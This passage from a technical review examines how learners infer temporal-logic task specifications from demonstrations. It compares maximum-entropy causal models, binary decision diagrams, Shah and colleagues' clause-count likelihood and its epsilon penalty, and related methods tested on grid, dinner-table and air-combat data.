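The agent then takes action a with probability exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)), where V(h) is the log-sum-exp of Q(h, a) over the actions. Researchers call this way of computing V the soft Bellman recursion. The ordinary Bellman recursion, which finds an optimal policy, uses the largest Q instead. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, so for large λ the two policies are nearly the same.

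Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call λ the rationality coefficient. At λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and its success probability rises with λ. A program can therefore use bisection to find the λ that gives a target success probability. It doubles λ until the success probability exceeds the target, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer.

In the single-gamble example, suppose the competence is 0.4. A coefficient of 2 gives a success probability of 0.37 and a coefficient of 4 gives 0.44, so the matching coefficient lies between them. The midpoint, 3, gives 0.41, so the search continues between 2 and 3. It converges to about 2.77. Ten halvings would reduce the original interval to a width of about 0.002.

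The search for λ can also fail. No agent in that example succeeds more than half the time, so no λ gives a competence of 0.9. The older model can still fit 0.9 because it can raise the gamble's probability of success. Ziebart and colleagues' derivation requires statistics that some policy can achieve, but a few lucky demonstrations can easily have a higher success rate than any policy could sustain. A program then needs an upper limit on λ or a competence set by hand.

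The values 1 and 0 for success and failure are arbitrary. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia observe that other pairs of values lead to the same policy, because the success probability still has to match and λ adjusts to compensate. The learner therefore doesn't need to choose a particular reward for success.

### What a failed attempt is worth

To compare a formula with "true", we divide the probability of a run under the formula by its probability under "true". In the causal model, the transition probabilities cancel. If |A| is the number of actions, the ratio is the product, over all steps, of |A| times the probability, under the formula, of the action the agent took. Luck affects this ratio only by changing the situations in which the agent makes its later choices.

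The table gives this ratio for the single-gamble example, with a competence of 0.4 in both models. Values above 1 favour the formula over "true".

| What the agent did | Older model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Took the risky action and succeeded | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Took the risky action and failed | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Took the alternative | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The older model cannot distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that never tried. Both runs violate the formula, so both get the same ratio, (1 − p)/(1 − q), where q is the probability of satisfying the formula by chance. In the causal model, the risky action is evidence for the formula whether or not it worked.

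Randomness also weakens the model's tendency to overfit by favouring ever narrower formulas, as Vazquez-Chanlatte points out. In the causal model, narrowing a formula can make the demonstrator's moves look reckless, because a slip would now lead to failure. In an extreme case, a formula permits only one recorded ten-move run, which includes one slip. An agent that copied every recorded action would reproduce the run with a probability of only about 0.023, because the slip would have to happen again at the same moment. With λ = 10, the model therefore gives the first recorded action a probability of at most 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a random agent. A far larger λ would bring the overfitting back, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia still regard good priors as essential.

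### Merging a billion histories

The simplest way to compute the recursion is to build a tree of all possible histories. On the grid, each step multiplies the number of histories by eight, because there are four actions and each one either works or slips. Ten steps give 8¹⁰ histories, about 1.07 billion, and fifteen give about 35 trillion. The calculation has to be repeated for every candidate formula and every value of λ that bisection tries.

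Most of these histories don't need separate treatment. Two histories have identical futures if they put the agent on the same tile at the same step and leave the formula's automaton in the same state. Once the agent has touched lava, nothing it does can change the result.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia exploit this with a binary decision diagram, as in the exact calculation of chance rates. Each step takes two bits for the action and five for the coin flips that determine the wind, so a ten-step run takes 70 bits. The diagram tests these bits one at a time. The program merges nodes with identical continuations and deletes any node whose two branches lead to the same place. It builds the diagram by combining smaller diagrams for the grid and the formula, so it never builds the full tree.

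The bits must follow the order of events, so at each step the action bits come before the coin flips. If a flip came first, the agent's choice could depend on a slip that had not happened yet, and the original flaw would return.

The recursion also works one bit at a time. The log-sum-exp of four values can be computed by taking the log-sum-exp of each of two pairs, then of the two results. Averages over fair coin flips can be split up in the same way.

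Deleted nodes need a small correction, however. If both branches of an action bit have value α, their log-sum-exp is α + ln 2, so every skipped action bit must add ln 2. A skipped coin flip adds nothing, because the average of α and α is α. In the ledge example, the agent's second move doesn't matter once it has taken the ledge, so the diagram skips two action bits. Without the correction, the ledge would have a value of 5 instead of 6.39, and the model would underestimate how often an imperfect agent takes it. The correction may matter little in practice, since Vazquez-Chanlatte ran the thesis experiments with and without it and saw no qualitative change.

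The size of the diagram has a guaranteed limit:

number of nodes ≤ τ · (log₂|A| + c) · 2ᶜ · |A| · |S| · |M|.

Here τ is the number of steps, c the number of coin flips per step, |S| the number of world states and |M| the number of memory states in the formula's automaton. Doubling the number of steps doubles the limit but squares the number of histories in the tree.

The limit is loose. For ten steps on 64 tiles with the five memory states of the recharging task, it is about 2.9 million nodes, but the actual diagram has 577. In the worst case, however, the automaton must store the entire history, and the exponential growth returns.

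Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia admit that the linear growth is "not too surprising". Someone who already has the formula's automaton could run the recursion on every combination of step, tile, action and memory state. This task would need 12,800 entries, which is more than the diagram needs, but an ordinary computer could easily handle them. The diagram's advantage is that it finds the useful merges automatically, including those that skip whole steps.

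Before the program can score a recorded run, it must still convert the agent's moves into coin flips, because the recording shows only where the agent went and the diagram takes flips as input. For each step, a logic solver finds flips that would have produced the recorded move. With only a few flips per step, this is easy to solve.

### Six runs, one of them a failure

The main experiment used the six unlabelled runs of the recharging task, including the one that failed because the agent kept slipping. On each move, the agent slipped left with probability 1/32. For each candidate formula, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose λ to match the fraction of the six runs that satisfied it. The table shows the log-likelihood of the six runs relative to "true" and the size of each diagram.

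| Formula | Relative log-likelihood | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three rules (the true task) | 27 | 577 |

The true task ranks first. No diagram took more than two seconds to build. A rule's value depends on the rules around it. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it when the drying rule is already present raises the score from 15 to 27. A learner that scored each rule separately would have discarded both the lava rule and the drying rule.

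The older model can't produce negative scores like these when it estimates competence from the data. One likely cause is that an agent whose only goal is to avoid lava has little reason to head for a charger, and none to take risks on the way. Purposeful movement is therefore evidence against "avoid lava" as a complete description of the task.

Another cause is the way λ was chosen. At λ = 0, the agent acts at random and every formula ties with "true", so no formula could score below zero if the learner chose the λ that made the recorded actions most likely. Gleave and Toyer show that matching the demonstrator's statistics is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, but only when the transitions in the data follow the world's true probabilities. This condition approximately holds for a large set of demonstrations, but six runs can be unusually lucky or unlucky.

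In the single-gamble example, matching the observed success rate can give a badly wrong λ. Suppose the agent takes the risky action in three of six runs and the alternative in the other three, and the gamble works every time. The actions look random, so the λ that fits them best is zero. But the success rate is 0.5, which an agent could sustain only by always taking the risky action. Matching that rate pushes λ towards infinity and drives the probability of the three runs with the alternative to zero. This is another reason to set the competence by hand when demonstrations are few, or to fit λ to the actions.

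### Inferring a task that nobody completed

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia then gave the learner a single run. The wind blew the agent off course as it headed for a charger, and it never completed the task. A person who could see the intended moves might still guess what the agent wanted. The researchers allowed fifteen steps, kept the slip probability at 1/32 and fixed the competence at 0.9.

The causal model ranked the true task first, with the run more than three times as likely under that task as under "avoid lava", "recharge" or "true". The older model ranked the true task last, with a relative log-likelihood of −3.17, compared with −3.16 for "recharge", −2.83 for "avoid lava" and 0 for "true".

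The older model could hardly have done better, because when a run violates a formula, the formula's likelihood ratio to "true" is (1 − p)/(1 − q), regardless of which actions the agent took. This ratio is below 1 whenever the demonstrator does better than chance (p > q), and it is lowest for the formula with the lowest chance rate q. If a run violates every candidate except "true", the strictest candidate must rank last. The published scores fit this expression if they are base-2 logarithms, which would imply chance rates of about 0.29, 0.11 and 0.10. The causal model can do better because it uses the moves the agent chose before the wind interfered.

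The result shows that inferring the task from a failed run is possible, but the true task's lead is modest. With equal priors on the four formulas, a threefold advantage over each alternative guarantees only that the true task's posterior is at least one half. A prior that favours short formulas could reverse the order, since the true task's formula is longer than either of its parts.

Both experiments are small and use hand-picked candidate formulas that include the correct one. The second had only four candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left the search for likely formulas to future work, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues later built a search around the same kind of model. A learner whose model ruled out slips would also have had to treat the agent's move into the lava as deliberate.

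## How can LTL formulas be scored without a model of the environment?

The maximum-entropy models compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, so they need a specification of which actions are possible and what each one tends to do. This is easy to provide for a grid, but very hard for a person's hands at a dinner table. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by estimating a formula's strictness from the formula alone. Its likelihood counts the formula's clauses, which are the requirements joined by "and". The count takes almost no computation and works the same way in every domain. It measures strictness well only if each clause is about as likely to hold by chance as to fail, and if the clauses do not overlap.

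### Always, eventually, and in what order

Shah and colleagues consider only formulas made of three types of clause:

- An "always" clause, G τ, requires the condition τ to hold throughout the run.
- An "eventually" clause, π → F ω, requires the demonstrator to complete a subtask ω at some point, if the condition π holds at the start.
- An ordering clause, π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), requires subtask 2 to remain undone until subtask 1 is complete, if π₁ holds at the start.

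For a table with a plate and a bowl, a formula might be

G clear ∧ (plate needed → F plate) ∧ (bowl needed → F bowl) ∧ (plate needed → (¬bowl U plate)).

Here "clear" is true while the demonstrator's wrists are away from the centrepiece, and "plate" is true when the plate is in its correct position. The conditions let one formula cover several menus. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dessert spoon, which belongs on the table only if the meal includes dessert.

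Besides the propositions, the learner receives a list of possible "always" conditions and a list of subtasks, and infers which clauses belong in the formula. This template makes the search manageable but excludes many tasks. It can express "recharge" and "avoid lava" but not the drying rule, because that rule takes effect when the agent gets wet, and the template's clauses can depend only on conditions at the start. To express that rule, someone would have to supply a ready-made proposition for "not recharging while wet".

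The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the order of the subtasks. Prior 1 puts all the subtasks in a single sequence and makes every sequence equally likely. Prior 2 divides them into chains, with a fixed order inside each chain and none between chains. Prior 3 arranges them in trees, where each subtask must precede everything that branches from it. With eight subtasks, prior 1 allows 40,320 orderings and prior 3 allows about 4.8 million.

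### Doubling the likelihood for each clause

Suppose a formula has N clauses. Each clause can be true or false, which gives 2ᴺ combinations, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. Following Laplace's classical definition of probability, Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely. The more clauses a formula has, the more remarkable it is that a run satisfies them all. Each run therefore contributes a weight to the formula:

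- 2ᴺ if the run satisfies the formula
- ε if the run violates it

The weights of separate runs multiply. If three runs satisfy both a nine-clause formula and a twelve-clause formula, the longer formula gets 2³ times the weight of the shorter one from each run, or 512 times the weight from all three.

These weights are not themselves probabilities of runs. Shah and colleagues give only their ratios, which are enough to compare formulas.

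They compare this clause-count likelihood with a flat one, which assigns 1 − ε to a run that satisfies the formula and ε to a run that violates it, for a small ε. The flat likelihood ignores how strict a formula is, so no formula can score above "true". Among formulas that fit every run, the ranking depends entirely on the prior.

### Powers of two and even numbers

Both likelihoods come from research on how people learn concepts. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers between 1 and 100 from an unknown set and asked how likely other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people overwhelmingly settled on the powers of two, although the even numbers fit just as well.

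Tenenbaum explains this with the size principle, which gives n random draws from a set of size |h| a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two (2 to 64), so one example favours the powers of two by a factor of about 8, and four examples by about 4,800. A Bayesian model with this likelihood explained 91 percent of the variance in people's ratings. A model with a flat likelihood explained only 74 percent because it could not reproduce how people's guesses sharpened with more examples.

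Counting a formula's clauses applies the size principle without measuring the set of runs that satisfy the formula. If each clause halves the number of permitted runs, a formula with N clauses permits a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of all runs, so each satisfying run is 2ᴺ times as likely as it would be under the formula "true", which permits every run.

The size principle assumes that the examples are random draws from the permitted set. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when told that the examples came from the concept, but even then they did not follow it consistently. People setting a table follow habits rather than choosing at random from all the acceptable ways to do it, so a learner that assumes random draws will mistake a shared habit for a rule.

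### When is a clause a fair coin?

In the maximum-entropy model, a satisfying run contributes a factor of p/q to a formula's score, where p is the demonstrator's competence and q is the formula's chance satisfaction rate. Shah and colleagues point out that their likelihood matches this ratio if p is close to 1 and each of the formula's N clauses independently has a 1/2 probability of being satisfied by chance, since then q = 2⁻ᴺ and p/q is approximately 2ᴺ. For a violating run, the maximum-entropy ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is close to 1 − p when q is small. The match therefore extends to violating runs only if ε is about equal to the demonstrator's failure rate, such as 0.05.

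Ordering clauses are not independent coins. If the plate precedes the small plate and the small plate precedes the bowl, the plate must precede the bowl. The template still counts this as a third clause, because it includes every pair in a chain and not just neighbours. Three clauses multiply the likelihood by 8, but someone who placed the three pieces in random order would get them right one time in six. The gap grows quickly with the length of the chain:

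| Pieces in the chain | Ordering clauses | Factor from counting clauses | Correct factor for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | about 268 million | 40,320 |

The likelihood thus exaggerates the evidence for long chains, and it does so again with every demonstration.

It can also give different scores to formulas that mean the same thing. The clause "plate needed → (¬bowl U plate)" already guarantees that a needed plate will reach the table, because "until" requires its second part to come true. Adding "plate needed → F plate" rules out no additional runs but doubles the likelihood for each demonstration. After ten demonstrations, the redundant version's likelihood is 1,024 times that of the shorter one. A maximum-entropy model would give them equal likelihoods, because a random run is equally likely to satisfy either one.

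A clause that cannot be violated causes the same problem. If the centrepiece were out of everyone's reach, every run would satisfy "always keep clear of the centrepiece", and each run would still double the likelihood. Without a model of the environment, the learner cannot distinguish a rule that people took care to follow from one they could not have broken. Whoever writes the list of candidate clauses therefore has to exclude those that cannot be violated.

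### Waypoints and threats

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that visits points on a plane while avoiding threats. The threats move to new random positions for each demonstration, and the agent doesn't have to visit a point that a threat covers. The researchers programmed the agent to follow a known formula so they could compare the inferred formulas with it. They measured similarity as the number of clauses two formulas share, divided by the number of distinct clauses across both.

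In scenario 1, the agent must visit four points in a fixed order. With prior 1, the clause-count likelihood recovered the complete formula better than the flat likelihood. Its posterior also narrowed to fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated, while the flat posterior did not. This may be because many incomplete formulas also fit the demonstrations. If all four visits and all five threats matter, the true formula has nine "always" and "eventually" clauses, and all 512 subsets of these clauses fit every demonstration. The flat likelihood cannot separate these subsets with any number of demonstrations. Under the clause-count likelihood, omitting one clause lowers a formula's likelihood by a factor of about a thousand after ten demonstrations.

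Scenario 2 has five points. Three must come in a fixed order, and the other two can come at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, priors 2 and 3 both put the true formula among the five most probable. Prior 1 cannot represent this task because it orders every point. In a third scenario with no ordering rules, Shah and colleagues report that priors 2 and 3 both ranked the true formula first after ten demonstrations.

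The choice of prior mattered more in scenario 1. Inference with prior 3 recovered more of the correct orderings from a few runs, but still missed some after 30 runs. With prior 2, it recovered fewer at first but later recovered the exact formula.

The inference took 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for fifty. TempLogIn, a rival program, needs bad runs as well as good ones. It took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses, none of which captured the temporal rules, and it did not finish within 24 hours when allowed five or ten clauses.

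These scenarios support the size principle, but they hardly test the violation penalty. The simulated agent always satisfies the true formula, so the learner never has to keep that formula despite a run that violates it.

### Fork before spoon

In the dinner-table experiment, six participants gave 71 demonstrations, covering four arrangements of up to eight pieces: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. Marks on the table showed where each piece belonged, and a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true formula has twelve clauses. One requires the wrists to stay away from the centrepiece, and eight require the needed pieces to reach their places. Because the plates and bowl form a stack, the other three require the dinner plate to be placed before the small plate and both to be placed before the bowl.

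The 2018 paper reports that, with prior 2, the model identified the true formula in all cases. Shah and colleagues later described the same result more cautiously, saying that the true formula was among the five most probable. With prior 3, the inferred formulas contained extra ordering rules. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the MAP formula still included one false rule, that the fork must come before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations broke it.

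Shah and colleagues regard extra orderings as fairly harmless, since a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. But a robot that used them to check other people's work would reject four of the 71 acceptable runs. The mistake barely lowers the similarity score. The MAP formula shares twelve of its thirteen clauses with the true one, for a similarity of 92 percent, so the paper's headline figure of over 90 percent similarity is compatible with a false rule.

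The habit may also be weaker than the 67 conforming runs suggest. The rule holds automatically unless the menu needs both a fork and a spoon. The likelihood is also calculated as if the runs were independent, but each person gave about twelve of them. Someone who reaches for the fork first will probably do so every time, and each repetition doubles the likelihood.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, found a similar problem in simulation when they compared a learner that received only demonstrations with one that could also ask a teacher to judge its own attempts. Both learners became about equally confident, but the formulas inferred from demonstrations alone were less similar to the true formula. The researchers suggest that repeated identical demonstrations lead the model to favour formulas with too many constraints.

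### How severe is the violation penalty?

Shah and colleagues chose ε so that one violating run would cancel the evidence of four satisfying runs. Four violations against 67 conforming runs might seem enough to eliminate a false rule, but that depends on what ε means. The 2018 paper and the 2023 journal version both set

ε = 4 · ln 2 · (|T| + |Ω| + ½|Ω|(|Ω| − 1)),

where |T| is the number of possible "always" conditions and |Ω| the number of subtasks. The bracket counts every possible clause. For the dinner table it is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, so ε is about 102.6. This cannot be a probability, and in the flat likelihood it would make 1 − ε negative.

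The stated purpose of ε suggests that it is a log-scale penalty. A satisfying run adds at most 37 ln 2 nats to a formula's log-likelihood, and four such runs add at most 102.6. A violating run would then have a log-weight of −102.6. But the printed equation divides 2ᴺ by ε, which treats ε as a raw weight. Shah and colleagues' poster for the same work also treats it as a raw weight.

The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the fork rule. The calculation below appears in neither version of the paper, and it assumes that all 71 runs satisfy the true formula. Adding the fork rule gains ln 2 for each of the 67 conforming runs, or 46.4 nats in total. For each of the other four runs, the formula with the fork rule gets the weight of a violation instead of the 12 ln 2 (8.3 nats) that the true formula gets. The table also includes a raw weight of 0.05, which corresponds to a demonstrator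 who fails one time in twenty.

| Meaning of ε | Cost per violation (nats) | Cost of four violations | Net gain from the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log penalty of 102.6 | 110.9 | 443.6 | −397 |
| Raw weight of 102.6 | 3.7 | 14.7 | +32 |
| Raw weight of 0.05 | 11.3 | 45.3 | +1 |

With a log penalty, the false rule should lose by a wide margin, because it would need 160 conforming runs to offset each violation. Even a formula with no ordering rules would score about 250 nats higher than the reported MAP formula. If the program used this penalty, its search must have missed many better formulas.

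A raw weight of 102.6 correctly predicts that the false rule wins, and the rule would still win if 11 of the 71 runs broke it. But this reading gives absurd results for short formulas. A satisfying run gives a formula with six clauses a weight of 2⁶ = 64, which is below 102.6, so the formula would score higher when a run violated it. If each clause holds with probability 1/2, a raw weight of 102.6 also implies that the demonstrator's competence is about 1 percent.

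Applying the stated purpose to the fork rule alone leads to the same error. Four violations would cancel the evidence from 16 conforming runs, and the remaining 51 would still favour the rule by 35 nats.

The prior does not explain the mistake either. The sampling procedures imply that prior 3 makes the true ordering ten times as probable as the one with the fork rule, while prior 2 makes it 2.6 times as probable. So if the false formula ranks above the true one under prior 3, it should also do so under prior 2, whatever the penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 report that prior 2 identified the truth in all cases, unless the sampler failed to find the most probable formula in at least one case. The later, more cautious wording is consistent with the false formula ranking above the true one under both priors.

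The problem would still be hard with a more sensible penalty. If ε is a raw weight, the true formula has the higher likelihood only when ε is below about 0.037, which corresponds to a demonstrator who succeeds more than 96 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, with competence estimated separately for each formula, would favour the true formula by only 2.2 nats if each clause held independently with probability 1/2. A harmless habit that appears in 94 percent of runs is hard to distinguish from a rule that people break 6 percent of the time, so the learner needs other evidence, such as a judgment on a run that places the spoon first.

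### What the conference reviewers objected to

In the published NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), one referee complained that the experiments reported only a single run, although different people would give different demonstrations each time. The referee also noted that the method needs high-quality demonstrations and asked how it would handle actions with random outcomes.

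The likelihood handles random outcomes poorly because it uses only the truth values of the propositions. A demonstration in which someone drops the bowl on the way to the table gets the same weight as one in which they never pick it up. The causal model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia can use the failed attempt as evidence, but it needs the transition probabilities that this method was designed to avoid.

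Another referee called the experiments "very weak" and far too simple, and doubted that the method would scale to the quest-based games that Shah and colleagues use as motivation. That criticism is fair, since the largest test had only eight subtasks. The same referee was wrong to say that the method must check all formulas of one length before trying longer ones. The paper describes that as a limitation of TempLogIn, whereas Shah and colleagues sample formulas of different lengths with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

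The third referee was enthusiastic but found it unclear how a ratio between two formulas serves as a likelihood. The confusion over ε suggests that the problem went beyond presentation. If the paper had written out the weight of a single run, a value of 102.6 for a violation would have been hard to overlook. The referee also suggested combining the three priors into one by choosing among them at random. This would add no new formulas, because prior 3 already allows every single sequence and every set of chains, but the user would no longer have to guess the task's structure.

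The 2023 version adds a third scenario and an extension to runs labelled as failures, which Shah and colleagues tested on simulated air exercises. These additions address some of the criticism, but the formula for ε is unchanged.

### Comparing a rule with unprompted behaviour

A learner can measure how often each rule holds when nobody intends it, instead of assuming that every clause holds by chance with probability 1/2. The box-packing method of Cuellar and colleagues does this by taking layouts that people or programs produced without the rule in mind and finding the fraction r of relevant objects that satisfy it. If the demonstrations contain m relevant objects in total, the estimated probability that they all satisfied the rule by accident is rᵐ, which the method compares with a cutoff of 0.05.

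This removes the worst fault of clause counting. No number of demonstrations can make a rule look intended if it always holds (r = 1), but a few are enough if it rarely holds by accident. The method needs examples of what people do when they are not following the rule, but it doesn't need a model of how they move.

The estimate also assumes that objects satisfy a rule independently of one another. Consider the rule that every orange must touch another orange to its north or south, in layouts with two oranges. If one orange satisfies the rule, the other must too. Suppose 30 percent of random layouts satisfy it. For two demonstrations, the formula gives 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, so the method accepts the rule as intended. The correct probability is 0.3², or 0.09, which is above the cutoff. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic but defend it because it keeps the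 calculation tractable.

They tested the method with 35 people. Each person saw eight layouts that followed twelve hidden rules, then made eight more with the same patterns. The program recovered each rule from the demonstrations of at least 74 percent of the people, and six of the rules from everyone's. When the participants wrote the rules themselves in the formal language, nine of the twelve each appeared in at most 20 percent of their answers. Descriptions in ordinary English did better, but almost nobody mentioned the last three rules. This is good evidence that demonstrations can reveal patterns that people follow without stating them. However, the comparison counts only the true rules the program found, not the false ones it added. With a cutoff of 0.05 for each rule, several false rules could be accepted from a long list of candidates.

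The study also compared two sources of unprompted layouts. The program placed objects at random for 20 participants, and for the other 15 it used 100 layouts that the first group had made during training, before seeing any patterns. Participants then rated how well a new layout, generated from the inferred rules, matched their own demonstrations. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and Cuellar and colleagues conclude that random placement is a reasonable substitute for human behaviour. With only 35 participants, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

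The choice of comparison runs could change the test's result. Suppose 20 people setting a dinner table all place the fork before the spoon. If the comparison runs place the pieces in random order, the chance of this happening unintentionally is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and the test accepts the rule that the fork must come before the spoon. If the comparison runs come from people who were free to use any order, and 94 percent of them placed the fork first, the chance is 0.94²⁰, or about 29 percent, and the test correctly treats the order as a habit.

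## What do labelled failures add?

A learner that sees only good runs can infer a formula that permits too much, or mistake a habit for a rule. Labels from someone who judges each run can correct both mistakes. A rejected run in which a wrist touches the centrepiece is evidence against every formula that allows that run. If the learner has wrongly inferred that the fork must come before the spoon, an accepted run with the spoon first is evidence against that rule. A rejected run cannot show that a formula is too strict, because a formula stricter than the correct one would reject it too.

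### One pattern succeeds and all the others fail

Shah and colleagues extended their clause-count likelihood to rejected runs. An accepted run that satisfies all N clauses of a formula still gets a weight of 2ᴺ. A rejected run can have any of the other 2ᴺ − 1 patterns of true and false clauses, so its weight is

2ᴺ / (2ᴺ − 1).

A rejected run that satisfies the formula gets the violation weight ε instead.

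| Clauses | Weight of an accepted run that satisfies the formula | Weight of a rejected run that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.032 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.0002 |

For a formula with one clause, an accepted run and a rejected run each double the likelihood. With five clauses, an accepted run multiplies it by 32 and a rejected run raises it by only 3 percent, so it takes about 109 rejected runs to match one accepted run. Most runs would violate a strict formula by chance, so rejected runs do little to distinguish between long formulas that all exclude them. A hundred such runs favour a five-clause formula over a twelve-clause one by a factor of about 23, whereas a single accepted run that satisfies both favours the longer formula by a factor of 128.

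Rejected runs matter far more when a formula wrongly allows them. If ε is 0.05, each rejected run makes such a formula about 20 times less likely relative to a five-clause formula that excludes the run. A few rejections can therefore eliminate the formula "true", which allows every run.

This works only if ε is small. The air-combat study described below has 26 possible clauses, for which the published equation gives ε ≈ 72. If ε were used directly as a weight, allowing a failed mission would make a formula at least 36 times more likely than excluding it would. For rejected runs, ε therefore makes sense only as a penalty on the log scale.

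### Twenty-four air missions

Shah and colleagues tested the extended model on simulated air-combat exercises. Each mission had 18 friendly aircraft and a varying number of enemies. An expert acting as mission commander judged 24 missions on three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learner received propositions such as "a strike aircraft has been shot down" and predicted the expert's verdicts. In four-fold cross-validation, it trained on 18 missions and predicted the other six, rotating until it had predicted every mission once.

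Shah and colleagues measured success with the weighted F1 score. For each outcome, F1 is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct, and the share of actual cases of that outcome that are correctly predicted. The weighted score averages the F1 scores of the two outcomes, weighting each by how often the outcome occurs. They first compared their model with recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and later added a transformer.

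| Objective | Bayesian model | Recurrent networks | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 | 0.86 |
| Destroy the target | 0.712 | 0.533 | 0.75 |
| Limit losses | 0.877 | 0.481 | 0.83 |

The recurrent networks were a weak baseline because they predicted the most common outcome every time, even on their training data. Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019) apparently used the same missions in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, and they report that 16 achieved air superiority and eight did not. Always predicting success on that split gives a weighted F1 of 0.533. The score of 0.481 is consistent with always predicting the more common outcome on a split of 15 to 9.

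These splits imply that the Bayesian model predicted 16, 17 and 21 of the 24 missions correctly for the three objectives. Always guessing the most common outcome gets 16, 16 and 15 right. For air superiority, the model was right no more often than this constant guess. Its F1 score was higher because it identified some of the failures, but it also wrongly predicted that some successes would fail. The model had a clear advantage only on the third objective.

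The transformer did better than Shah and colleagues' model on two of the three objectives. Their results therefore do not support the claim, in the conclusion of the 2023 version, that the model matches the expert better than supervised learning does. With 24 missions and one expert, small differences mean little, and the model's lead on the third objective is about one mission.

In a further test, the researchers removed the failures from the training data. The transformer then predicted success every time, while the Bayesian model detected 63, 100 and 63 percent of the failures. This supports the claim that the Bayesian model can learn from successes alone, but a formula that rejected every mission would also detect every failure. The F1 scores don't resolve this, because at least one doesn't match the test set the researchers describe. That set has all the failures and a fifth of the successes,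 so always predicting success should score about 0.12 for air superiority, but they report 0.50.

### Conditions that merely accompany success

When Shah and colleagues trained the model on all 24 missions, its formulas fitted almost every verdict, with F1 scores of 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959. The formulas also contained unnecessary conditions. The formula for destroying the target required the friendly side to shoot down every hostile aircraft.

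The third objective is the clearest case because its definition is already a formula with one clause, which requires that losses always stay at or below a quarter. The learned formula had five more clauses, such as requirements that nobody ever fire on the strike aircraft and that these aircraft eventually release their weapons. Shah and colleagues explain that these conditions often occurred in successful missions.

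The likelihood favours such additions even when the learner has plenty of failures. Suppose 15 missions succeed, nine fail, and all the successes happen to meet the five extra conditions. The successes then add 15 · 5 · ln 2, or 52 nats, to the longer formula's log-likelihood. The nine failures violate both formulas and favour the shorter one by only 6 nats. The prior also favours the longer formula, since it includes each of these clauses with probability 0.8. The learner needs an accepted mission that breaks an extra condition, such as one with few losses in which the strike aircraft turn back without releasing their weapons.

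There is also a more basic problem with rewarding strictness here. The size principle assumes that someone produced the runs by following the formula. In the air study, the missions unfolded with varied outcomes and the expert judged them afterwards. The probability of each mission is then the same under every candidate formula, and only the probability of its label changes:

P(runs, labels | φ) = P(runs) · P(labels | runs, φ).

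In the flat likelihood, where the expert mislabels a run with probability η, each label that agrees with the formula contributes a factor of 1 − η and each label that disagrees contributes η. The five extra conditions would not raise this likelihood, so any preference for short formulas would remove them.

### Explaining the difference between two sets

Kim and colleagues use a likelihood of this kind to find what distinguishes two sets of traces. They want a formula that the traces in set A satisfy and those in set B violate. Each trace contributes one factor:

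- in set A, 1 − α if it satisfies the formula and α if it does not
- in set B, 1 − β if it violates the formula and β if it does not

The paper sets both α and β to 0.01. It allows them to differ so that one set can be given more importance, but they are then no longer labelling error rates, because a run that satisfies the formula would be in set A with probability 1 − α and in set B with probability β, which sum to one only if α = β.

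Each candidate formula joins several instances of one template, such as "always p" or "if p occurs, q follows". The prior multiplies a formula's probability by 0.7 for each added clause, which favours shorter formulas.

Kim and colleagues generated traces from six standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing vehicles, at three sizes each. For each problem and size, they drew 20 random formulas, and for each formula they generated 20 traces that satisfied it and 20 that violated it. The formulas their program inferred classified 94 to 100 percent of the traces correctly on average, and each search took less than five seconds. A rival program that looks for the shortest formula with no mistakes exceeded its five-minute limit in 202 of the 360 cases.

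The inferred formulas almost always included the one that generated the traces, but often among many others. On the largest problem of one type, the program returned an average of 114 formulas per case. That is useful for someone who wants several explanations, but the labels don't determine which formula a robot should use if it needs only one.

The researchers tested the effect of noise by swapping random traces between the two sets. With a quarter of the traces swapped, the inferred formulas still classified more than 90 percent of the original traces correctly. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 40 percent were swapped. The rival program found no formula when 10 percent or more were swapped.

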